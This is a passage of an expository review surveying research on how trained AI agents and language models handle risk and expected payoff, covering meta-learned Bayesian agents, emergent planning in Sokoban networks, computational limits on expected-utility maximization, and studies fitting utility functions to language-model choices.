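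Translation from the trained network to the Bayesian machine worked well. Translation in the other direction often produced the wrong outputs, probably because the trained network keeps distinctions that do not matter. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the Bayesian machine the same counts and so the same state, but they may leave the trained network in two different states, and no translation can turn the Bayesian machine's one state into both.

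The states alone are weak evidence, because even untrained networks in the button tasks often had states that translated well into win and loss counts. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network gives almost every history its own state, from which a translator can recover the counts. The agreement in outputs is more informative, since it shows that the trained network uses its memory to choose well.

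Even so, a network could agree with the Bayesian machine without calculating expectations as it plays. The researchers' own Bayesian solution for the buttons used Gittins indices. A Gittins index is a number, computed in advance for each possible record of a button, that combines the button's expected payout with the value of learning more about it. During an episode, the machine only keeps its counts and presses the button with the higher index. A network could have learned something equivalent to those indices. It would then track the evidence as a Bayesian would, but might not respond correctly if a win on one button suddenly became worth three times as much.

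### Urns with adjustable risk

Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, used the same kind of training to study risk directly. Their agents chose between two urns of ten marbles each and received the reward for one marble drawn at random, which was 1 for green, 0 for white and −1 for red. One urn held marbles of a single colour, and the other held a mixture. In the main version, the agents could see every marble before choosing, so they had enough information to calculate each urn's average reward.

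The researchers made agents cautious or bold by rigging the draws in training. If T(o) is the true probability of result o, and V(o) is the value that the agent currently gives it, the rigged probability is proportional to

T(o) × exp(βV(o))

When β is negative, bad results come up more often than the mix of marbles implies, and when it is positive, good results do. The agent therefore learns to value an urn at roughly its mean plus β times its variance. For an urn with five green and five red marbles, β = −1 lowers the chance of drawing green from 50% to 12% if the agent's values match the rewards. The urn's average reward in training is then −0.76, so an agent that maximizes expected return learns to avoid it.

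In tests, the single-colour urn always held white marbles, so choosing it always gave a payoff of zero. Grau-Moya and colleagues tested five agents on all 66 possible mixtures in the other urn, with 100 arrangements of the marbles for each mixture, or 33,000 choices per setting. Agents trained with β = −1 chose the certain urn most of the time, and agents trained with higher β took more risks. By the formula, an ideal agent with β = −1 would choose the mixed urn only if it held more than seven green marbles for each red one.

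These agents still learned from average returns. Their caution came from the difference between the marbles they saw and the results they experienced.

With β = 0, the draws were fair, and an ideal agent would take the mixed urn exactly when it held more green marbles than red. Agents trained on expected return came close to this but were not fully risk-neutral, even though the task was very simple and the odds were visible. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that noise in the training updates or the overestimation that affects Q-learning, the method they used here, may have caused this, but they did not test either.

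The experiment gives less evidence about how the agents reached their estimates. The training algorithm taught the network to output an average return for each urn, and the program then chose the urn with the higher estimate, much as C51's designers programmed it to choose the action with the highest mean return. The network could estimate the mixed urn's return correctly by subtracting the number of red marbles from the number of green ones. Because each colour's reward never changed, it did not need to multiply prizes by probabilities. Grau-Moya and colleagues say that an agent trained this way may compute beliefs internally but generally does not have to.

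In another version, the agents could not see the marbles and had to learn from up to 20 draws. They always began with the certain urn, both at β = 0 and below it. One draw from an urn of a single colour reveals everything about it, so this is a sensible first step even for a risk-neutral agent and need not indicate risk aversion.

### Planning inside model-free agents

MuZero searches because its designers programmed it to, but researchers have also found planning in networks that nobody programmed to plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can make a level unsolvable with one wrong push. The agent is a network that has a memory and runs several rounds of computation before each move.

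Researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. Both did far better than probes that received only the board. The predictions also improved when the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving, which suggests that it was still working on its plan.

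To test whether these plans influence behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They then altered the agent's internal activity so that it represented a plan to use the long route. Depending on the layer they altered, the agent solved 90% to 99% of levels by the long route when they redirected the agent itself, and 56% to 81% when they redirected a box. Similar changes in random directions succeeded in about 28% to 34% of levels for the agent and 4% to 31% for a box.

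Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a similar Sokoban network. The network stores its plan in grids of numbers called path channels. A high value on a square means that the plan is to push a box from that square in the channel's direction. Learned connections extend each path one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another route can form. When routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker one.

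Their interventions support this account. Removing the stored contents of the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. Removing the contents of 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference. The researchers also strengthened the connections that extend paths, which enabled the network to solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

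The Sokoban results are good evidence that ordinary training on reward can produce a network that represents the consequences of its actions and uses them to revise its plans. They are not evidence that the network computes expectations over chance outcomes, because a push in Sokoban always has the same result. The network can compare routes by whether they work and how long they are. In a game with dice, a network that planned might weigh several possible results by their probabilities, or it might plan for the most likely result and ignore the rest. These two methods give the same moves in Sokoban.

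### Calculations that language models write out

Language models can write out an expected-value calculation. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) reproduces an example in which a model compares a certain gain of 0.5, an even chance of 1, and a one-in-four chance of 2. The model correctly calculates that each option has an expected value of 0.5 and writes that a risk-neutral decision maker would be indifferent. The paper reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, nevertheless chose the certain gain every time, so something other than the written calculation determined the choice. One answer described choosing the certain gain as a natural way to break the tie.

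A model that can do the calculation may also fail to use it within a larger task. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) studied questions that a model could either answer, at the risk of a penalty, or refuse. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4 and a refusal scores 0, answering has a positive expected score only when the model is more than 80% likely to be right. To apply this rule, the model has to find an answer, judge its own confidence and compare the expected scores. Models chose more rationally when the researchers turned the questions into plain gambles, which left only the last step, than when they had to combine all three.

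Evidence from inside the models is so far less definite. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) reports recordings of the internal activity of two small open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, at each betting decision. The researchers could recover signs of irrational betting from this activity, but the clearest sign varied by task. The activity therefore carries information about how the model bets, but these results do not identify a stored probability, prize or average.

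### When exact maximization is infeasible

Some decisions are too hard for any policy to get exactly right. Peter Bossaerts, Nitin Yadav and Carsten Murawski argued in *Uncertainty and Computational Complexity* (2018) that maximizing expected utility is computationally intractable in most situations, because the work required grows too fast with the size of the problem. A standard example is packing a bag with the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. With 50 items there are about 10¹⁵ possible sets, and no known method is fast for every large case. Sokoban is at least as hard in general. A trained network has a fixed size and does a limited amount of computation per step, so it cannot avoid this problem by storing all the answers.

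Bossaerts and colleagues add that gathering random samples and updating beliefs by Bayes' rule is often a poor way to reduce this kind of uncertainty. The layout of a Sokoban level already determines whether it is solvable, but trying a thousand random sequences of pushes may reveal almost nothing about the answer.

The difficulty of maximizing expected utility also depends on the utility function. Suppose an agent must choose in advance between a safe and a risky button on each of 50 different machines. If it is risk-neutral in total coins, it can compare the average payoffs on each machine separately. It can't do this if its utility is the square root of the total, because the best choice on one machine can then depend on its choices on the others. With two copies of the original machine, for example, pressing Safe on both gives an expected utility of 8.9, pressing Risky on both gives 8.5,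 and pressing one of each gives 9.1. With 50 different machines, there are again about 10¹⁵ combinations to compare.

In *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2022), Modibo Camara proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, an agent whose choices are both feasible to compute and consistent with expected utility must behave as if it divided its decisions into groups and handled each separately, which economists call choice bracketing. He also showed that an agent with limited computing power can sometimes do better by its own standards if it uses shortcuts that are inconsistent with maximizing the expectation of any utility function. Training on reward favours whichever shortcut earns more, so on such problems it could select against consistency with expected utility.

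Approximation can also change how a policy treats risk. Suppose a policy estimates the value of each button by simulating nine presses and averaging the results. A button that pays 10,000 coins 1% of the time averages 100 coins per press, but 91% of such estimates contain no win, so the policy usually presses Safe for 40. Another button pays 50 coins 99% of the time and costs 10,000 otherwise. It loses about 50 coins per press on average, yet the policy prefers it to Safe 91% of the time. Even with 50 simulated presses, the policy would miss the rare result 61% of the time. The policy compares only estimated averages, with no penalty or bonus for spread, but it usually turns down long shots with high average payoffs and accepts small gains that carry a risk of disaster. An agent like this would probably refuse a tiny chance of an enormous prize, even when a risk-neutral agent would accept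 it.

These results describe the hardest cases, or policies that use a particular shortcut. A policy can still come close to the highest expected return if most training situations are easy, or if its shortcut suits them. Its errors in other situations may not be consistent with any single utility function. But when a policy chooses between two buttons with the odds displayed, the exact calculation takes one multiplication, so a lack of computing power doesn't explain a wrong choice.

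## Attitudes to risk measured in language models

When a question states the prizes and the odds, a language model can work out each option's average payoff with a few multiplications. Its choices then show whether it follows that average, prefers certainty, or does neither consistently. Researchers have tested dozens of models this way. Some choose almost exactly as a risk-neutral agent would. Others are risk-averse, and many change their answers when someone rearranges the question.

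### From choices to a utility function

The basic method comes from experiments on people. Researchers ask a model to choose between two gambles, repeat the question because the answers vary, and record how often it picks each option. They then look for a utility function that would produce those frequencies.

With the two buttons, for example, a researcher could keep Risky at an even chance of 100 coins or nothing and vary what Safe pays. A model that is risk-neutral in coins switches to Risky when Safe pays less than 50 coins, and a model with square-root utility switches when it pays less than 25. Many different utility functions produce the same switching point, so the researcher also has to vary the prizes and the odds to tell them apart.

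Real answers shift gradually around the switching point. A fitted description therefore needs a rule that turns utilities into probabilities, and a common one is

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k[U(A) − U(B)]))

where U is expected utility and k measures how decisive the model is. If A's expected utility is 5 higher than B's, a model with k = 0.04 chooses A 55% of the time, and one with k = 1.5 does so more than 99.9% of the time. Both have the same preferences, but a few sampled answers would reveal them only in the second model.

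### Whether any utility function fits

A fitting program always returns a best function, even if no function describes the choices well. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, observe that many earlier studies interpreted fitted functions without closely checking how well they fit. They generated random pairs of gambles and fitted a wide range of utility functions to the choices of six small open models. The table shows how often each model's best-fitting function correctly predicted choices held back from the fitting. Guessing would be right half the time.

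| Model | Type | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Pre-trained on text only | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Pre-trained on text only | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tuned to follow instructions | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Tuned to follow instructions | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | Specialized in mathematics | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | Trained to imitate a reasoning model | 60% |

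Instruction tuning made the choices more regular, and those of the model that imitated a reasoning model were the hardest to describe. But low predictive accuracy can mean that a model is either indifferent or inconsistent. Some pairs in the study had options with equal averages, and a risk-neutral model has no preference between such options. If half the pairs were like this and the model chose at random in each of them, even a perfect description of it would predict only 75% of its choices. Wang and colleagues also noticed that reasoning models sometimes gave different advice for different circumstances, or kept reasoning without answering.

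In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to a much broader set of outcomes than sums of money. They asked models to choose between pairs of descriptions of states of the world. They reported that larger models had more coherent preferences, and that the utility of a lottery in these models was closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes. Expected utility theory requires the two to be equal, but a model can meet this requirement without being risk-neutral about money. One objection is that a forced choice produces an answer even when a model has no preference, so a fitted utility may partly reflect habits of answering.

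### How closely models follow the average payoff

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with a hypothetical agent that always maximizes expected payoff. The models included seven widely used commercial ones and several checkpoints from the training of Olmo 3, an open model family. All the questions came from three pairs of gambles, and every gamble had a payoff of zero if it failed.

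| Option A | Option B | Average of A | Average of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 | 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The researchers also turned the gains into losses, swapped the order of the options, and varied whether they asked for an explanation. Some versions gave the odds, and others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. Each model answered each of 324 versions ten times. The researchers gave the same pairs to 360 people in the United States.

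The commercial models fell into two groups. The choices of the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated with the imaginary agent's at 0.86 to 1. For GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Ge and colleagues call conversational models, the correlations were below 0.5. The people's choices correlated with the agent's at only 0.14, partly because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected payoff. But no commercial model had a correlation above 0.42 with the people, so the conversational models were not simply making human mistakes.

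When a list of past payoffs replaced the stated odds, every commercial model's choices moved away from maximizing expected payoff. The shift was moderate for the reasoning models among them and large for the conversational ones. Most of the smaller open reasoning models also changed their choices a great deal. A model may therefore maximize expected payoff when it is given the odds but not when it has to estimate them.

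These three pairs cannot distinguish risk neutrality from moderate risk aversion. Suppose an agent's utility is its payoff raised to some power, with losses treated as the mirror image of gains. A power of 1 makes it risk-neutral, and a power of 0.5 gives square-root utility. Any power from 0.74 to 1.23 leads to the same choices as maximizing expected payoff on all three pairs. An agent with a power of 0.75 would match the imaginary agent on every stated gamble in the study, but it would press Safe on the original machine because it values an even chance of 100 coins at slightly less than 40.

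The fitted functions, which each combine a power with a distortion of the probabilities, have the same weakness. Taken alone, the fitted power of 0.87 for GPT-5.1 suggests mild risk aversion and the 1.33 for Olmo-3-7B-Think suggests risk-seeking, yet both functions reproduce their models' choices between stated gambles almost perfectly. Ge and colleagues advise caution in interpreting these parameters. Their results are good evidence that reasoning models chose consistently and close to expected payoff on these pairs, but weaker evidence that the models are exactly risk neutral.

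### Risk aversion in portfolio choices

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used a task with many more trade-offs between return and risk. They told each of twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B, the average return and standard deviation of two annual investment portfolios and asked for a single-letter reply. The models answered without a reasoning stage.

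For the seven open models, the researchers read the strength of each preference directly from the logits, the scores a model assigns to each candidate for the next word or symbol. At the standard sampling setting, the difference between the logits for "A" and "B" is the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B, so it corresponds to k[U(A) − U(B)] in the choice rule. For the five closed models, they estimated the strength of each preference by sampling repeated answers.

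They assumed that a model values a portfolio at

V = m − c(s² + m²)

where m is the average return in percent, s is the standard deviation, and c measures risk aversion. This is the expected value of the utility function x − cx², where x is the return. A model with c = 0 considers only the average.

All twelve models had a positive c, ranging from about 0.003 for Qwen3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. This range is wide enough to change which portfolio a model would choose. Suppose one portfolio averages 10% with a standard deviation of 30%, and another averages 3% with a standard deviation of 10%. Their values are 10 − 1,000c and 3 − 109c, so the first has the higher value if c is below 0.0079. Qwen3 8B would choose the first portfolio and Ministral 3 8B the second.

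After the researchers corrected for the order of the options, the formula accounted for 89% to 98% of the variation in the open models' logit differences. To check the method, they tuned a copy of Llama 3.1 8B toward a c of 0.0045 and estimated its c at 0.0046. But the formula can hold only over a limited range of returns. With Ministral's c, utility peaks at a return of 44% and falls at higher returns.

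### Order, wording and irrelevant options

All twelve models preferred a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk, and their preferences were rarely cyclic. But when Buchanan and Foster offered them two identical portfolios labelled with different letters, most models strongly favoured one letter. This supports the objection to forced choices, since a strong preference between identical options cannot be a response to their contents.

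Position bias mattered most in close decisions. The researchers showed the open models each pair of portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. This never happened when one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14% of cases where the higher return came with a higher risk, and in 42% of cases where the two portfolios had about equal utility.

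Another test added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. Under the choice rule, the addition should not change the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other. Economists call this condition independence of irrelevant alternatives. Every model violated it. Gemma 4 31B's average score is equivalent to the odds changing by a factor of about 15. For Llama 3.1 8B, the most stable model, the equivalent factor is about 1.2.

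Part of that gap comes from the scale of the logits. For the same difference in utility, Gemma's logits differ nearly 40 times as much as Llama's, so a disturbance of the same relative size changes Gemma's odds far more. A large change in the odds also may not change which portfolio the model prefers. If the odds fall from 1,000:1 to 67:1, the model still almost always picks the same portfolio. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the ranking of options is fairly stable, but the strength of preference is not.

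Rewording the question can change the measured attitude to risk. The table shows c for four of the open models under three prompts: the original, a compact list of the same figures, and a version with more neutral verbs.

| Model | Original | Compact list | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
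| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |

Gemma's attitude to risk hardly changes with the wording, but Llama goes from one of the most risk-averse models to almost risk-neutral. In the earlier example, both Llama and Ministral would choose the cautious portfolio under the original wording and the riskier one under either alternative. No single utility function over returns can describe those choices.

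In the study by Ge and colleagues, the reasoning models and the conversational models also differed in how sensitive they were to presentation. The order of the options and whether the gambles were presented as gains or losses had almost no effect on the reasoning models. Both strongly affected the conversational models, which were more sensitive to gain and loss framing than the human participants were.

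Explicit instructions have larger effects. Wang and colleagues gave their models a 13-question test of risk tolerance for investors. Higher scores mean more willingness to take risks. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 23 with a neutral prompt, 45 when told to be aggressive and 16 when told to be cautious. With the neutral prompt, all six models fell into the test's "average" category, although their choices between gambles followed quite different patterns.

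### Consistency across tasks

An attitude to risk is more useful for prediction if it carries over from one kind of decision to another. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tested whether it does with six models and 100 people. The participants steered a simulated drone through wind and obstacles, assigned urgency levels to simulated patients, and divided money among assets with different volatility. In each task, they also rated the danger from 0 to 100.

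The researchers sorted decisions into five categories, from most cautious to most aggressive, and estimated how each participant's decisions depended on its danger rating. They then averaged the expected decision over all possible ratings to give each participant a score from 1 to 5. This distinguishes a model that acts boldly because it rates the danger as low from one that does so even when it rates the danger as high.

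Five of the six models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Max) ranked in the same order of caution in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the most aggressive at flying the drone but the most cautious in the patient and investment tasks. Across all six models, the patient and investment rankings were identical, but the drone ranking agreed only weakly with them.

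These scores do not measure a utility function. Two models might treat a situation identically but rate its danger as 40 and 60, and the model with the higher rating would then look bolder. In the drone task, the models rated the danger after the flight, so their own decisions could have influenced the rating. The patient task penalized underestimating urgency more than overestimating it, so even an agent that was risk-neutral about its score would have leaned toward caution. The study is therefore evidence of stable differences in how these models act on the danger they report, but it doesn't show how any of them would choose between a guaranteed reward and a gamble.

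Sun and colleagues also found that the models' scores covered a narrower range than the people's. They attribute this to training that steers models toward an average human attitude. Six models would usually span a narrower range than 100 people anyway, so the comparison would have to include more models to support that explanation.

### Why the studies disagree

The most obvious difference between the studies is which models they tested. Ge and colleagues found nearly risk-neutral choices in reasoning models, while Buchanan and Foster tested only models that answered immediately. Models with similar names can also differ. Qwen2.5-Math-7B appears to follow expected payoff closely in one study, and its attitude to risk is hard to describe in another, but Ge and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned version, and Wang and colleagues list the model without that label.

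The portfolio task can also detect milder risk aversion than the three pairs of stated gambles can. A mildly risk-averse agent makes the same choices as a risk-neutral agent on the gambles, but would decide many of the portfolio task's hundreds of trade-offs differently. The same model could therefore produce both results.

Models may also answer portfolio questions differently from questions about plain gambles. Investment advice routinely recommends giving up some return for safety, and the portfolio question states the standard deviation next to the average return. A model that has learned from such advice could be cautious about portfolios but choose plain gambles by their average payoff. This is a conjecture, because none of the four studies gave the same models both kinds of question with matched stakes.

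Logits and sampled answers also capture different stages of a decision. The logits for a one-letter reply show a model's immediate inclination, including small preferences that rarely affect its answer. A sampled answer from a reasoning model comes after the model has had a chance to calculate. Buchanan and Foster describe their result as the preference a model has before it reasons.

### Why reasoning models might follow expected payoff

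Reasoning models come closest to maximizing expected payoff, which may be because developers train them heavily to maximize expected reward. But much of that reward is binary, and binary reward cannot favor one attitude to risky returns over another. Developers also commonly train conversational models on reward, using human ratings, and those models do not show the same pattern.

The Olmo 3 checkpoints give more direct evidence against this explanation. Olmo-3-7B-Think was trained first on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check. After the worked examples alone, the model already chose between stated gambles much as the finished model did. The conversational version of Olmo started from the same checkpoint, but its choices ended up grouped with those of the other conversational models. Ge and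 colleagues found no systematic effect of the two later stages and suggest that the worked examples may be the main source of the difference.

The evidence is less clear for gambles presented as lists of past payoffs. On these, the small Olmo model's choices became much more regular during the later stages of training, and most of the change came before reinforcement learning. The larger Olmo model's choices were already regular after training on the worked examples. Reward could also have influenced the models indirectly if reward-trained models wrote those examples.

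A rival explanation is that a reasoning model treats the gamble as an arithmetic problem, calculates both averages and reports the larger. This fits a comparison of three pairs of open models, in which the version trained for mathematical reasoning always came closer to maximizing expected payoff than its conversational counterpart. A model could also have learned from textbooks that the option with the higher average is "rational". In either case, its answer would show how it solves a familiar type of problem, but might not show what it would do with its own resources.

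This explanation is an inference that none of the four studies tests directly. The paired models differ in more than their mathematical training, since the reasoning versions usually also write more before they answer. Writing more does not seem to be enough by itself to make a model risk-neutral. When Buchanan and Foster asked four models to explain their reasoning before choosing a portfolio, all four chose more decisively, but c fell in two, rose in the other two, and stayed above zero in all of them. The question states both portfolios' averages, so a model that simply chose the larger one would have had a c of zero. However, none of the four was a model that Ge and colleagues had found to be near-neutral.

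In the stated and past-payoff gambles, most conversational models chose more in line with expected payoff when asked for a one-sentence explanation, but often moved back when asked for a mathematical one instead. The prompt asked for a choice "plus" an explanation, so a model could choose first and calculate afterwards. Ge and colleagues did not test whether the order mattered.

Another check is to multiply every prize by a million, which should not change the choice of a model that only compares average prizes. A model could also be cautious only when the averages are equal. It would then take the certain gain in those cases and look risk-neutral in all others.

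A clearer test would give one model the same gamble as an exercise and as a decision within a longer task, without asking it to calculate. If the model chose the option with the higher average payoff only in the exercise, that would support the arithmetic explanation. If it chose that option in both settings, it would be more plausible that the model generally favors higher expected payoffs.

### Newer models and real stakes

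None of the four studies includes a model released after June 2026. Buchanan and Foster chose from models available that month but left out reasoning models. Sun and colleagues tested more capable systems, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, but did not fit utility functions to the models' choices. The commercial models that Ge and colleagues found to be nearly risk-neutral are older still.

The stakes were also all hypothetical or simulated. No model could keep or spend its winnings, or lose resources it would need after the test. The drone task came closest to having lasting consequences, because each move used battery power, collisions used more, and a flight could last up to 100 steps. But every flight began with a full battery.
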